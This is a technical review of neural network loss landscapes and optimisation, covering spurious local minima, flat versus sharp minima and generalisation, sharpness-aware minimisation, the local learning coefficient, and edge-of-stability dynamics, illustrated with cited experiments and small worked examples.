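Safran and Shamir (2017) found in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that high dimension alone does not remove poor local minima in nonlinear networks. They trained one small network to imitate another on random inputs. Each network summed the outputs of several ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The learner had at least as many units as the target, so a loss of zero was always possible. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes and counted the runs that ended at a local minimum with a loss above zero.

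| Units in the target | Runs trapped, same number of units | Runs trapped, one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

A computer run never reaches a gradient of exactly zero, so Safran and Shamir used exact arithmetic to prove that a true local minimum lay within two millionths of each stopping point they counted. When both networks had 20 units, the learner had 400 weights and 94 per cent of runs got trapped in such minima, which should hardly exist according to the simple counting argument.

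The trapped runs still ended with fairly low loss, though. At 20 units their average loss was 0.033, compared with about 3.4 for always predicting the target's average output. With two or more extra units, no run got trapped at any size tested, up to 20 units in the learner. Adding extra units helped far more than moving to a larger problem with more weights.

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proves a theorem that shows one way spare units can help. In certain very wide networks, all the parameter settings with loss at or below any chosen level form a single connected region. So from any point, some path leads to losses arbitrarily close to the lowest possible without ever going uphill. The proof required the first hidden layer to have twice as many neurons as there are training examples. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*,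 reduced this to one more neuron than examples.

The proof works by freeing neurons one at a time. If a layer has more neurons than training examples, at least one neuron's outputs on the training data are a weighted sum of the other neurons' outputs. One can gradually reduce that neuron's outgoing weights to zero and adjust the others' outgoing weights to compensate, without changing the network's output on the training data. The neuron's incoming weights can then take any values without affecting the loss. By repeating this, one can make the first layer of one network match that of another without raising the loss.

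With exactly as many neurons as examples, the result can fail even in a network with one hidden layer, so the bound is tight for such networks. It is also far from practice, since MNIST has 60,000 training images and the theorem would need a first layer of at least 60,001 neurons. The later layers must also narrow towards the output, and the nonlinear operation must never be flat. The second condition rules out replacing negative numbers with zero but allows a variant that only shrinks them.

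Poor minima also exist in networks of ordinary width. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, prove that a network whose units replace negative numbers with zero inherits the local minima of simple linear models. They make the constant terms in each layer, called biases, so large that every unit stays active on every training example. The network then acts as a linear model on the training data, and continues to do so after any small change to the weights. If it matches the best linear model, no small change will improve it.

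On CIFAR-10, a network that started from standard random weights reached a training loss of 0.0061. One that started as a copy of a trained linear classifier stalled after its loss fell from 1.5702 to 1.5699. With biases drawn at random between −50 and 50, training ended at a loss of 2.3153, slightly worse than the 2.3026 that results from giving all ten classes equal probability. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that networks avoid such high-loss minima because people have refined the starting weights and training methods over the years. The explanation claim therefore has to include the starting weights, which in these experiments determine whether training succeeds and not just which minimum it reaches.

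Nguyen's theorem does not rule out all minima of this sort. In a wide enough network, there may be a path out of such a minimum along which the loss stays constant and then falls, but the gradient is zero on the flat part and so does not indicate which direction to follow.

### Paths between solutions

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, measured a network's loss along the straight line from its initial parameters to its trained ones. In most of the seven models they tried, the loss fell smoothly all the way. One model had a low barrier near the start, and another had a poor local minimum on the line, which SGD had gone around. They concluded that SGD succeeds because these tasks are relatively easy to optimise.

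Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment, measuring the loss on test data, and got the same smooth curve on MNIST but different curves for later networks. The loss stayed high along most of the line for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, and until the very end for a larger one trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs.

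Frankle also measured the loss along straight lines from later stages of training to the final weights. A barrier appeared after about 16 of 62,560 updates in the CIFAR-10 networks and about 256 of 112,590 in the ImageNet network. The barriers disappeared after about 2,000 and 8,000 updates in the two CIFAR-10 networks and 50,000 in the ImageNet network. SGD's actual path can bend, so it did not necessarily have to climb over a barrier on the straight line. Still, these barriers make the smooth slope from the starting weights poor evidence that the landscape is simple.

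The same is true of barriers between separately trained networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found a barrier on the straight line between two solutions, but they also pointed out that in linear networks such a line can cross a barrier even when both points lie in the same connected valley, because the valley curves. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov and colleagues found that for practical networks, a path made of two straight segments could join two solutions with almost no change in accuracy. Draxler and colleagues independently discovered such connecting curves at the same time.

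Many of the barriers on straight lines between trained networks may come from the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but moves the network to a different point in the landscape. A layer of 500 neurons has more than 10^1134 possible orders. Halfway along the line between two networks, each neuron is the average of two that may compute quite different things, so the averaged network can have a high loss even if both originals have a low loss.

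Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, review the evidence for this explanation. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that the solutions SGD finds all lie in one basin if one ignores the order of the neurons. A year later, *Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth and colleagues, gave examples in which the loss barrier on the straight line between two networks vanished once their neurons were matched. Wang and colleagues caution that low-loss paths between trained networks do not prove that all solutions that generalise well belong to a single connected set.

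### How many dimensions training uses

Training may not end at a critical point of any kind. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained networks with 819,557 parameters on MNIST and recorded the weights as they changed. Every network had stopped making errors on the training data by the hundredth pass, but the weights kept moving long distances. Lipton concluded that the networks were crossing large flat basins. However, the training objective also included a penalty on large weights, which can keep falling after the errors reach zero, so some of this movement may still have been lowering the objective.

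Lipton also asked how many directions a training path occupies. The two directions that best fit one path accounted for 81.39 per cent of its variance, and the best ten for 95.63 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that training uses only a tiny part of the space, because a long random walk with no preferred direction gives similar ones when the space has very many dimensions. In such a walk, the kth best direction accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the best two cover 76 per cent and the best ten cover 94 per cent.

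A more direct test is to restrict training to a few directions from the start. One can write the parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed matrix and z is a short list of numbers, and train only z. The smallest number of entries in z that still gives good performance is called the intrinsic dimension. Wang and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2018) among the evidence that networks can train successfully in subspaces with far fewer dimensions than they have parameters. Such a result shows that a small subspace can be enough, but ordinary training might still use many more directions.

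Evidence about ordinary training comes partly from the Hessian. Huang and Deng report that the Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, and that SGD tends to align with the directions of the large ones. Gur-Ari and colleagues (2018) argued that gradient descent happens in a tiny subspace. Mao and colleagues (2024) found that the predictions of many different networks follow the same low-dimensional manifold, or curved surface, during training, but networks with similar predictions can have very different weights.

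Wang and colleagues add a caveat from Song and colleagues (2025), who question whether a single dominant subspace really exists. A loss with two parameters shows why the direction of the gradient can mislead:

L(x, y) = 50x² + 0.005y²

This is a narrow ravine, steep across and almost level along its floor. At x = 0.01 and y = 10, the slope is 1 across the ravine and 0.1 along it, so 99 per cent of the squared length of the gradient comes from x. But x contributes only 0.005 to the loss, while y contributes 0.5. If training could move only in the steep direction, it would follow nearly all of the gradient but remove only about one per cent of the loss.

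## Flat and sharp minima

A large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training data about equally well, but some do much better than others on new data. The flat-minima hypothesis is that the settings at flat minima tend to generalise better. If it is right, the shape of the landscape around a solution partly explains how the network behaves on new inputs.

### Why flat minima might generalise better

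The simplest argument is that new data give a slightly different landscape. Suppose the minimum for new data lies a distance d from the minimum for the training data, in a direction where the curvature is s. A network at the training minimum then has an extra loss of about ½sd² on the new data. With d = 0.1, the extra loss is about 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and 0.5 if it is 100.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that the weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to describe. They can be rounded more coarsely before the loss rises much. If the curvature in a direction is 100 times smaller, the tolerable error is ten times as large, which saves one decimal digit, or about 3.3 bits, in that direction. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, connect this with the minimum description length principle, which holds that statistical models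 that take fewer bits to describe generalise better. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, recalls that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also required a minimum to be equally flat for each parameter.

PAC-Bayes bounds make a similar idea precise. They put an upper limit on the average error, on new data, of a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution q, usually a cloud around the trained weights. The limit is the cloud's average error on the training data plus a term that grows with KL(q ‖ p), where p is a distribution fixed before anyone looks at the training data. At a flat minimum the cloud can be wide without raising the training error, and Huang and Deng explain that this tightens the bound. If p is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, narrowing q's standard deviation from 0.1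 to 0.01 in one direction adds about 2.3 to the KL term, which is the same 3.3 bits measured in natural logarithms. In practice the bounds seldom guarantee much. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) wrote that almost all existing bounds were too loose to be informative about the networks people were using.

Physicists use a related quantity called local entropy, which is high where a setting of the weights has exponentially many low-loss neighbours. Huang and Deng describe results for simple networks with discrete weights. The landscapes of these networks contain many isolated solutions, but the solutions that random search methods can reach tend to form dense clusters.

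### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues made the hypothesis popular with an experiment on batch size. They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data, and ran each setup from five random starts. They then searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss, letting each weight move by up to 0.001 plus 0.1 per cent of its size. Their sharpness score is the rise in loss from the solution to that highest point, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution.

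| Data and network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallower | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallower | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deeper | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

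Large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy every time, although nearly all the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small batches pushes training out of sharp basins, and that large batches have too little noise to do this. But the difference in sharpness does not predict how far accuracy falls. On MNIST, the large-batch solutions were about 167 times as sharp as the small-batch ones, and their accuracy was 0.2 points lower. With the shallower CIFAR-100 network, they were nine times as sharp, but their accuracy was 3.1 points lower.

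Later work also found ways to train with large batches without the penalty. A batch of 5,000 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images allows only ten updates per pass through the data, compared with 196 for a batch of 256. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the reply *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the penalty to this shortage of updates and removed it by adjusting the number of updates. The survey adds that researchers trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images, with no loss of accuracy, by setting the learning rate in proportion to the batch size after starting with a lower rate.

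Recent work still finds a correlation between sharpness and generalisation. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reports small experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, differed by a factor of 11.8 between batch sizes, and generalisation differed by 1.61 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues warn against inferring causation from results like this, because a change in batch size could affect sharpness and generalisation separately.

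### The same function at any sharpness

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection, which the two-weight network illustrates. Its minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have a sharpness of 2 and about 100, but they compute the same function and so generalise equally well. Multiplying one weight and dividing the other by the same number can make the sharpness arbitrarily large, and at (1000, 0.001) it is about a million.

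The same trick works in practical networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by a positive α multiplies its output by α, and dividing the outgoing weights by α cancels the change. For every minimum with some curvature, there are therefore arbitrarily sharp minima that compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling can make many of the Hessian's eigenvalues large at once, so averaging the curvature over directions does not solve the problem.

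Measuring flatness by the highest loss within a fixed distance also fails. At (1000, 0.001), a step of 0.001 can set the second weight to zero, and the network then outputs zero for every input. Defining flatness as the volume of the connected low-loss region doesn't help either, because that volume is infinite. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 when ab is between 0.9 and 1.1. The part of this strip with a between 1 and 10 has an area of 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, and each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area, even though the strip gets thinner.

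So a network can generalise well without being flat. The objection leaves open whether training ever finds the extremely sharp counterparts. If it rarely does, sharpness could still predict generalisation among the networks people actually train, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

### Measures that allow for scale

One response is to use adaptive sharpness measures, which scale each change in a weight by the weight's size. In the two-weight network, changing a by a fraction u and b by a fraction v turns the product ab into ab(1 + u)(1 + v). On the curve ab = 1, the loss then depends only on u and v, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same rescaled sharpness, which is 2 when measured by curvature.

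Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as the batch size, learning rate and number of layers, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second data set brought the total above 10,000. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted generalisation.

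They scored each measure by rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, −1 if it gets every pair wrong, and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Measures based on sharpness did best overall. The leading one, which was based on the worst change and adjusted for the size of the weights, scored 0.484, so it ordered about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. Without that adjustment it scored 0.400. The number of parameters scored −0.175, so larger networks tended to generalise better.

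Averages like these can hide failures. When only dropout (randomly switching off units during training) varied, the leading measure's score fell to 0.148 and the version without scaling scored −0.359. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 of the measures in each experimental setting separately. For every measure, it found at least one setting in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction.

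### Training for flatness

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the hypothesis into a training method. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding that worst point exactly would take too long, so the program takes one step of length ρ straight uphill, calculates the gradient there, and applies it at the original position:

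v = ρ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + v)

The two-weight network shows how SAM favours flat minima. At (10, 0.101) the product is slightly too high, and the ordinary slope for a is only 0.001. With ρ = 0.05, SAM instead measures the slope near (10, 0.151), where it is 0.077. At (10, 0.099), on the other side of the valley, SAM gets a slope of −0.025. A run that keeps crossing the valley floor therefore lowers a more than it raises it, and drifts towards (1, 1). In this network the drift doesn't improve generalisation, because the function stays the same.

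SAM often helps in practical networks. Each SAM update takes two gradient calculations, so Foret and colleagues allowed the runs without SAM up to twice as many passes through the data. For one wide network, SAM lowered the test error from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1 to 12.8 per cent on CIFAR-100. It also made training more robust to wrong labels, by about as much as methods designed for that purpose.

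These gains are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they look. The update above omits a second-derivative term from the exact gradient of the objective. When Foret and colleagues restored this term in an initial experiment, the results got worse, which is surprising if SAM works by minimising its stated objective. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found three situations in two-layer networks. In the first, flatness provably guarantees generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and so do the networks that sharpness minimisation finds. In the third, such bad flat networks exist, but sharpness minimisation still finds networks that generalise well, so something other than flatness must help explain its success.

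Takeishi uses SAM to help estimate unknown quantities in physical models. Scientists sometimes combine a physical model, such as the equation of a pendulum, with a neural network that covers what the equation leaves out. If the network is flexible enough, it can fit the data with any frequency in the equation, so the fit no longer reveals the pendulum's true frequency. Takeishi's method looks for flatness only in the network's weights, on the assumption that a good value for the frequency leaves the network a simple function to learn. Flatness in the frequency itself would be a bad sign, because it would mean the data hardly constrain it.

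### Where the correlation fails

Most of the early evidence came from small image networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness mainly on transformers, the network design behind current language models. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. Where it was negative, flatter networks tended to have higher errors.

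They also took 50 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but on one set of unusual sentences their error rates ranged from about 45 to 95 per cent. Sharpness barely helped to tell the good copies from the bad, as the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

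A third group consisted of versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The sharper versions did better on sketches and other unusual pictures. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest this is because high learning rates, which go with flatter solutions, also overwrite features during fine-tuning that CLIP had learned from a much larger collection of images. A low learning rate preserves those features and leaves the network in a sharper solution. When training starts from random weights, there are no learned features to overwrite, and a high learning rate often helps. Sharpness may thus reflect the learning rate, which can help or harm generalisation depending on the situation.

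To check whether transformers or large data sets had caused the earlier result, they trained 200 residual networks, an older type, on CIFAR-10. Sharpness predicted test error well among networks trained with the same kinds of image alteration. Across all 200 networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another.

A simple model suggests that no single measure can work everywhere. The model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and each coefficient is a product of two weights, as in the two-weight network. With a suitable scaling, average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest of them. Coefficients of (3, 0, 0) have a sum of 3 and a maximum of 3, while (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) has a sum of 4.5 and a maximum of 1.5. The first network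 is therefore flatter by the average measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The average measure is the better guide if only a few inputs actually matter, and the worst-case measure is better if all of them matter about equally. Choosing between them requires information about the data that is not in the landscape around one minimum.

### The flattest regions

Low sharpness does not always mean that a network has learned well. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) reached the regions of lowest sharpness and found that many of the networks there had learned almost nothing. They developed a method that picks nearly the largest step with which gradient descent still converges, and applied it to several types of network, each trained on 5,000 images.

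With K classes and a squared-error loss, sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) cannot fall below 2/K, which is 0.2 for ten classes. The last layer adds a bias to each output, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to that bias is always 2/K. This derivative is a diagonal entry of the Hessian, and the largest eigenvalue is never smaller than a diagonal entry. Some runs reached this bound within the first 100 updates and stayed there. Their accuracy was no better than random guessing, and for ten classes their loss remained at 0.09, the loss of a network that outputs 0.1 for every class.

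In these runs at least one layer had more than 95 per cent of its units at zero. The gradients for the hidden layers dropped to around 0.0001, and little besides the last layer's biases kept changing. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so the runs were near a saddle point. The two-weight network can get stuck in a similar way at the origin, a saddle point where the output is always zero. The sharpness there is 1, compared with 2 at the flattest minimum.

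Other runs came close to the floor later, after 1,200 updates or more, but did not reach it. These often ended with low training loss and high test accuracy. Galli and colleagues then kept the step size below K, which holds the sharpness slightly above 2/K because of how sharpness changes during training. With this limit, runs that had previously failed succeeded. Further tests with random batches, transformers and the cross-entropy loss also linked early arrival in very flat regions to poor training.

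This result does not refute the original hypothesis, which compares minima that fit the training data equally well, because the failed runs did not fit the data at all. MCML's *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), a summary from the Munich research centre where three of the authors work, also says that flatness still matters. But the experiments do rule out low sharpness as a goal in itself. Galli and colleagues add that their claims about test accuracy need confirmation on more than 5,000 images.

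### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many equivalent settings, asks a different question about the neighbourhood of a minimum. Take all the settings near a minimum θ* whose loss is within ε of the loss at θ*, and call their volume V(ε). As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks too, roughly as

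V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m a whole number, usually 1 in simple cases. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of a network's complexity. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the definition with a ball around θ*, and counting only the settings inside it avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found.

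For a one-parameter loss of ½sx², the settings within the tolerance ε extend √(2ε/s) to either side of the minimum. The width is proportional to ε^½, so λ = ½, and the curvature s affects only the constant c. For a loss of x⁴, which is much flatter near its minimum, the width is proportional to ε^¼, so λ = ¼. A bowl that curves upwards in d directions has λ = d/2, and directions in which the loss does not change add nothing to λ.

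In the two-weight network, the low-loss settings near any point of the curve ab = 1 form a narrow strip. The strip is about seven times narrower near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1). Reducing the loss tolerance by a factor of 100 makes the strip ten times narrower in both places, so λ is ½ everywhere on the curve. Neither the rescaling that changes the sharpness from 2 to 100 nor any other smooth, reversible change of coordinates affects λ, because such changes multiply small volumes by a nearly constant factor.

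With n training examples, Bayes' rule gives most of the weight around a minimum to settings whose average loss is within about 1/n of the lowest. The volume of these settings falls roughly as n^−λ. If two regions fit 10,000 examples equally well, one with λ = ½ and the other with λ = 1, then n^−λ is 1/100 for the first and 1/10,000 for the second. Bayesian learning therefore gives more weight to the region with the lower λ, and the difference grows with the amount of data. This does not establish whether gradient descent also favours that region. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a low λ as a sign of low effective complexity and reports that λ can distinguish networks trained in different ways even when their training losses are similar.

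Nobody can calculate such volumes exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by letting the weights wander randomly around the solution and recording how much the loss rises. An extra term pulls the weights back towards the starting point. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which tracks λ while small networks learn to sort lists, explains that the pull must be weak enough for the samples to cover the minimum but strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring ones. The estimate therefore depends partly on how the researcher sets up the sampling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that the sampling can also take many passes through the data, and presents a faster way to measure volume.

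In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues used such estimates to divide the training of small transformers into stages, with boundaries where the estimated coefficient stopped rising or falling. The stages matched changes in what the networks could do. A small language model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases, and later developed internal parts that could continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The training loss fell too smoothly to show most of these changes. The coefficient indicated when the network was reorganising, but the researchers had to examine the network's behaviour and internal parts to find out what it had learned.

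### What flatness shows about a network's function

Sharpness in the ordinary sense describes how a network stores its function. If rounding raises the second weight by 0.05, the slope computed by the two-weight network at (1, 1) changes from 1 to 1.05, while the slope computed by the one at (10, 0.1) changes from 1 to 1.5. Sharpness is therefore useful to know before compressing a network or running it on imprecise hardware. It does not distinguish the functions of the two networks, which are identical until the weights are disturbed.

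Adaptive sharpness and the local learning coefficient come closer to describing the function, because they give the same value to both of these networks. But they don't measure whether the function is right. Suppose again that someone has recorded the single training example as y = 1.1 when the correct value is 1. Training then ends on the curve ab = 1.1, where the coefficient is ½, the same as for the correct rule. The adaptive sharpness is 2.42 instead of 2, but only because the slope is larger. If the correct value were 1.1 and the recorded one 1, the wrong network would have the lower adaptive sharpness.

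## Whether training really minimises the loss

Measurements of training runs show that the loss often rises from one step to the next, the weights bounce from side to side, and some runs keep improving while the slope under them gets steeper. These findings contradict much of the common picture of training as a ball that rolls downhill and comes to rest at a minimum. Critics can fairly ask whether "minimising the loss" describes training at all.

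### The limit on curvature

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x ← (1 − ηS)x

If the curvature S is below 1/η, where η is the learning rate, the distance x from the bottom shrinks smoothly. Between 1/η and 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it than before. Above 2/η, each step lands further away on the opposite side, and the run diverges. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a bowl that has a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At a learning rate of 0.09, the limit 2/η is 22.2, and the run converges. At 0.11, the limit is 18.2, and the run diverges in the steeper direction.

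For the two-weight network f(x) = abx, a learning rate of 0.05 sets the sharpness limit at 40. The minimum at (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2 and attracts nearby runs, while the one at (10, 0.1) has a sharpness of about 100 and repels them. A run from (10, 0.101) starts with almost no loss, but its error changes sign and grows about fourfold with each of the first few steps, and the weights soon diverge.

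Crossing the limit does not always make training diverge. From (7, 0.15), where the sharpness is about 49, the loss rises from 0.001 to 27 in 15 steps at the same learning rate. The large swings reduce a, and the run then settles near (5.24, 0.19), where the sharpness is 27.5. Lewkowycz and colleagues found similar behaviour in practical networks in 2020 and called it a catapult.

### The edge of stability

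Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks on all their training data at every step, which removes the noise of random batches, and tracked the sharpness. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η, a rise they call progressive sharpening. It then stayed at or just above that value, while the loss went up and down over short stretches but fell over long ones. They named this regime the edge of stability and found it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer trained on text. Galli and colleagues relied on the same behaviour when they limited the step size to keep runs out of the flattest regions.

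In one test, the researchers trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to climb from about 200 towards the new limit of 300. Descent on the loss had been pushing the network towards sharper regions, and the larger step size had kept the sharpness from rising further.

Smaller steps would avoid the edge but make training much slower. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained an image network called VGG with steps close to zero, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a rate of 0.16, for which the limit is only 12.5, training took 329 steps. They also found that a textbook rule meant to lower the loss at every step, which resets the learning rate each time to one divided by the current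 sharpness, did worse than a fixed rate that often raised the loss.

The pattern has exceptions. Sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with the cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops near the end of training. With random batches, large learning rates and small batches still keep sharpness lower, but it does not settle at a value predictable from the learning rate alone. The value 2/η therefore does not reliably predict sharpness in most practical networks.

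### Why the swings stay bounded

A valley whose steepness varies along its length shows what stops the run from diverging. Suppose the loss is ½S(z)x², where x is the distance across the valley and z is the position along it. The push across the valley, −S(z)x, changes direction whenever the run jumps to the other wall, so it largely cancels out. The push along the valley, −½S′(z)x², keeps pointing towards the gentler part because x² is positive on both walls, and it becomes four times as strong when the swing doubles.

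Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, show that the same effect occurs for losses in general. It comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the usual analysis with slopes and curvatures leaves out. In their simplified model, x is the swing in the sharpest direction and y is the sharpness minus 2/η:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

α measures how strongly descent on the loss raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. While the swing is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once the sharpness passes the limit, y is positive and the swing grows. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below the limit, the swing shrinks and the cycle begins again. After a change of variables, these equations match a standard model of predator and prey populations.

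Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge approximately minimises L(θ) subject to the constraint that S(θ) stays at or below 2/η. Their proof assumes that only one curvature reaches the limit, but in practice several often do.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handle any number of such curvatures by averaging out the swings. They describe the smoothed path of the weights w with a differential equation. With one curvature at the limit it is

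dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared swing. The second term acts as a penalty on sharpness. Nobody has to tune its strength, because only one value keeps the sharpness from rising past the limit:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is positive when descent on the loss would raise the sharpness. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation describes ordinary gradient descent with very small steps.

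One test used a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. The actual weights stayed close to the path the flow predicted and moved far from the path predicted when the swings are ignored. The flow also predicted the average size of the swings. It becomes less accurate when the learning rate is very large or the loss spikes, and tends to do worse with cross-entropy than with squared error.

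This work also answers part of the criticism. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss along the central flow never rises. The average loss of the actual run is approximately

L(w) + (total variance of the swings)/η

so the loss can jump about while the smoothed path keeps going downhill. It does so more slowly than it would without the penalty, because the flow drops the part of the gradient that would push the sharpness past the limit.

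The learning rate therefore affects the route as well as the speed. Halving it doubles the maximum sharpness at which training is stable, so the weights can stay in regions that were previously unstable. Two runs with the same landscape and starting weights can end at different networks just because their learning rates differ. Cohen, Damian and colleagues find a related effect in RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of slopes. Its swings steer the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

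### Runs that do not come to rest

Mathematicians often judge an optimisation method by whether it reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the gradient over the whole training set during several runs. With well-performing methods, the gradient shrank on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. It hardly shrank for the language model GPT-2, and it grew on ImageNet, even though training kept making progress.

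Such measurements can arise when the weights swing from side to side across a valley. In the narrow ravine considered earlier, the steep direction supplied almost all of the gradient but hardly any of the loss. The central-flow experiments showed the same imbalance in real networks, where the gradient was much smaller on the smoothed path than at the actual weights. The gradient can therefore be large even while the weights make steady progress along the valley floor. Since the flow applies only to training without random batches, this is at most a partial explanation of the GPT-2 and ImageNet results.

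A network's behaviour can also settle while its weights are still moving. In Lipton's networks, the weights kept changing long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training data. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) points out that some statistics of the learned function can reach a stable distribution, whatever the starting weights, even if the weights never converge. Such a run can reach a low loss and a stable level of performance without finding a minimum in the strict sense.

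### The landscape during language model pretraining

Most of these experiments used small networks and image data. For *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters on educational web text, and checked the main findings on models with up to 530 million parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 5,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these.

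Early in training, the trend was the opposite of progressive sharpening. Sharpness was extremely low at the random starting weights, jumped after the first update, then fell steeply. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain warmup, the common practice of gradually raising the learning rate at the start. When they cut warmup to 16 updates, the loss spiked or stopped falling near the end of warmup, and larger learning rates caused larger spikes. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate over an eightfold range, but not beyond it.

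It is unclear why the trend differs from that in earlier work. The language model runs used different data, random batches and AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW gives each weight its own step size, so the stability limit applies to curvature adjusted for those step sizes. Zhou and colleagues plot the steep fall in the curvature of the ordinary Hessian, which does not imply a fall in the adjusted curvature.

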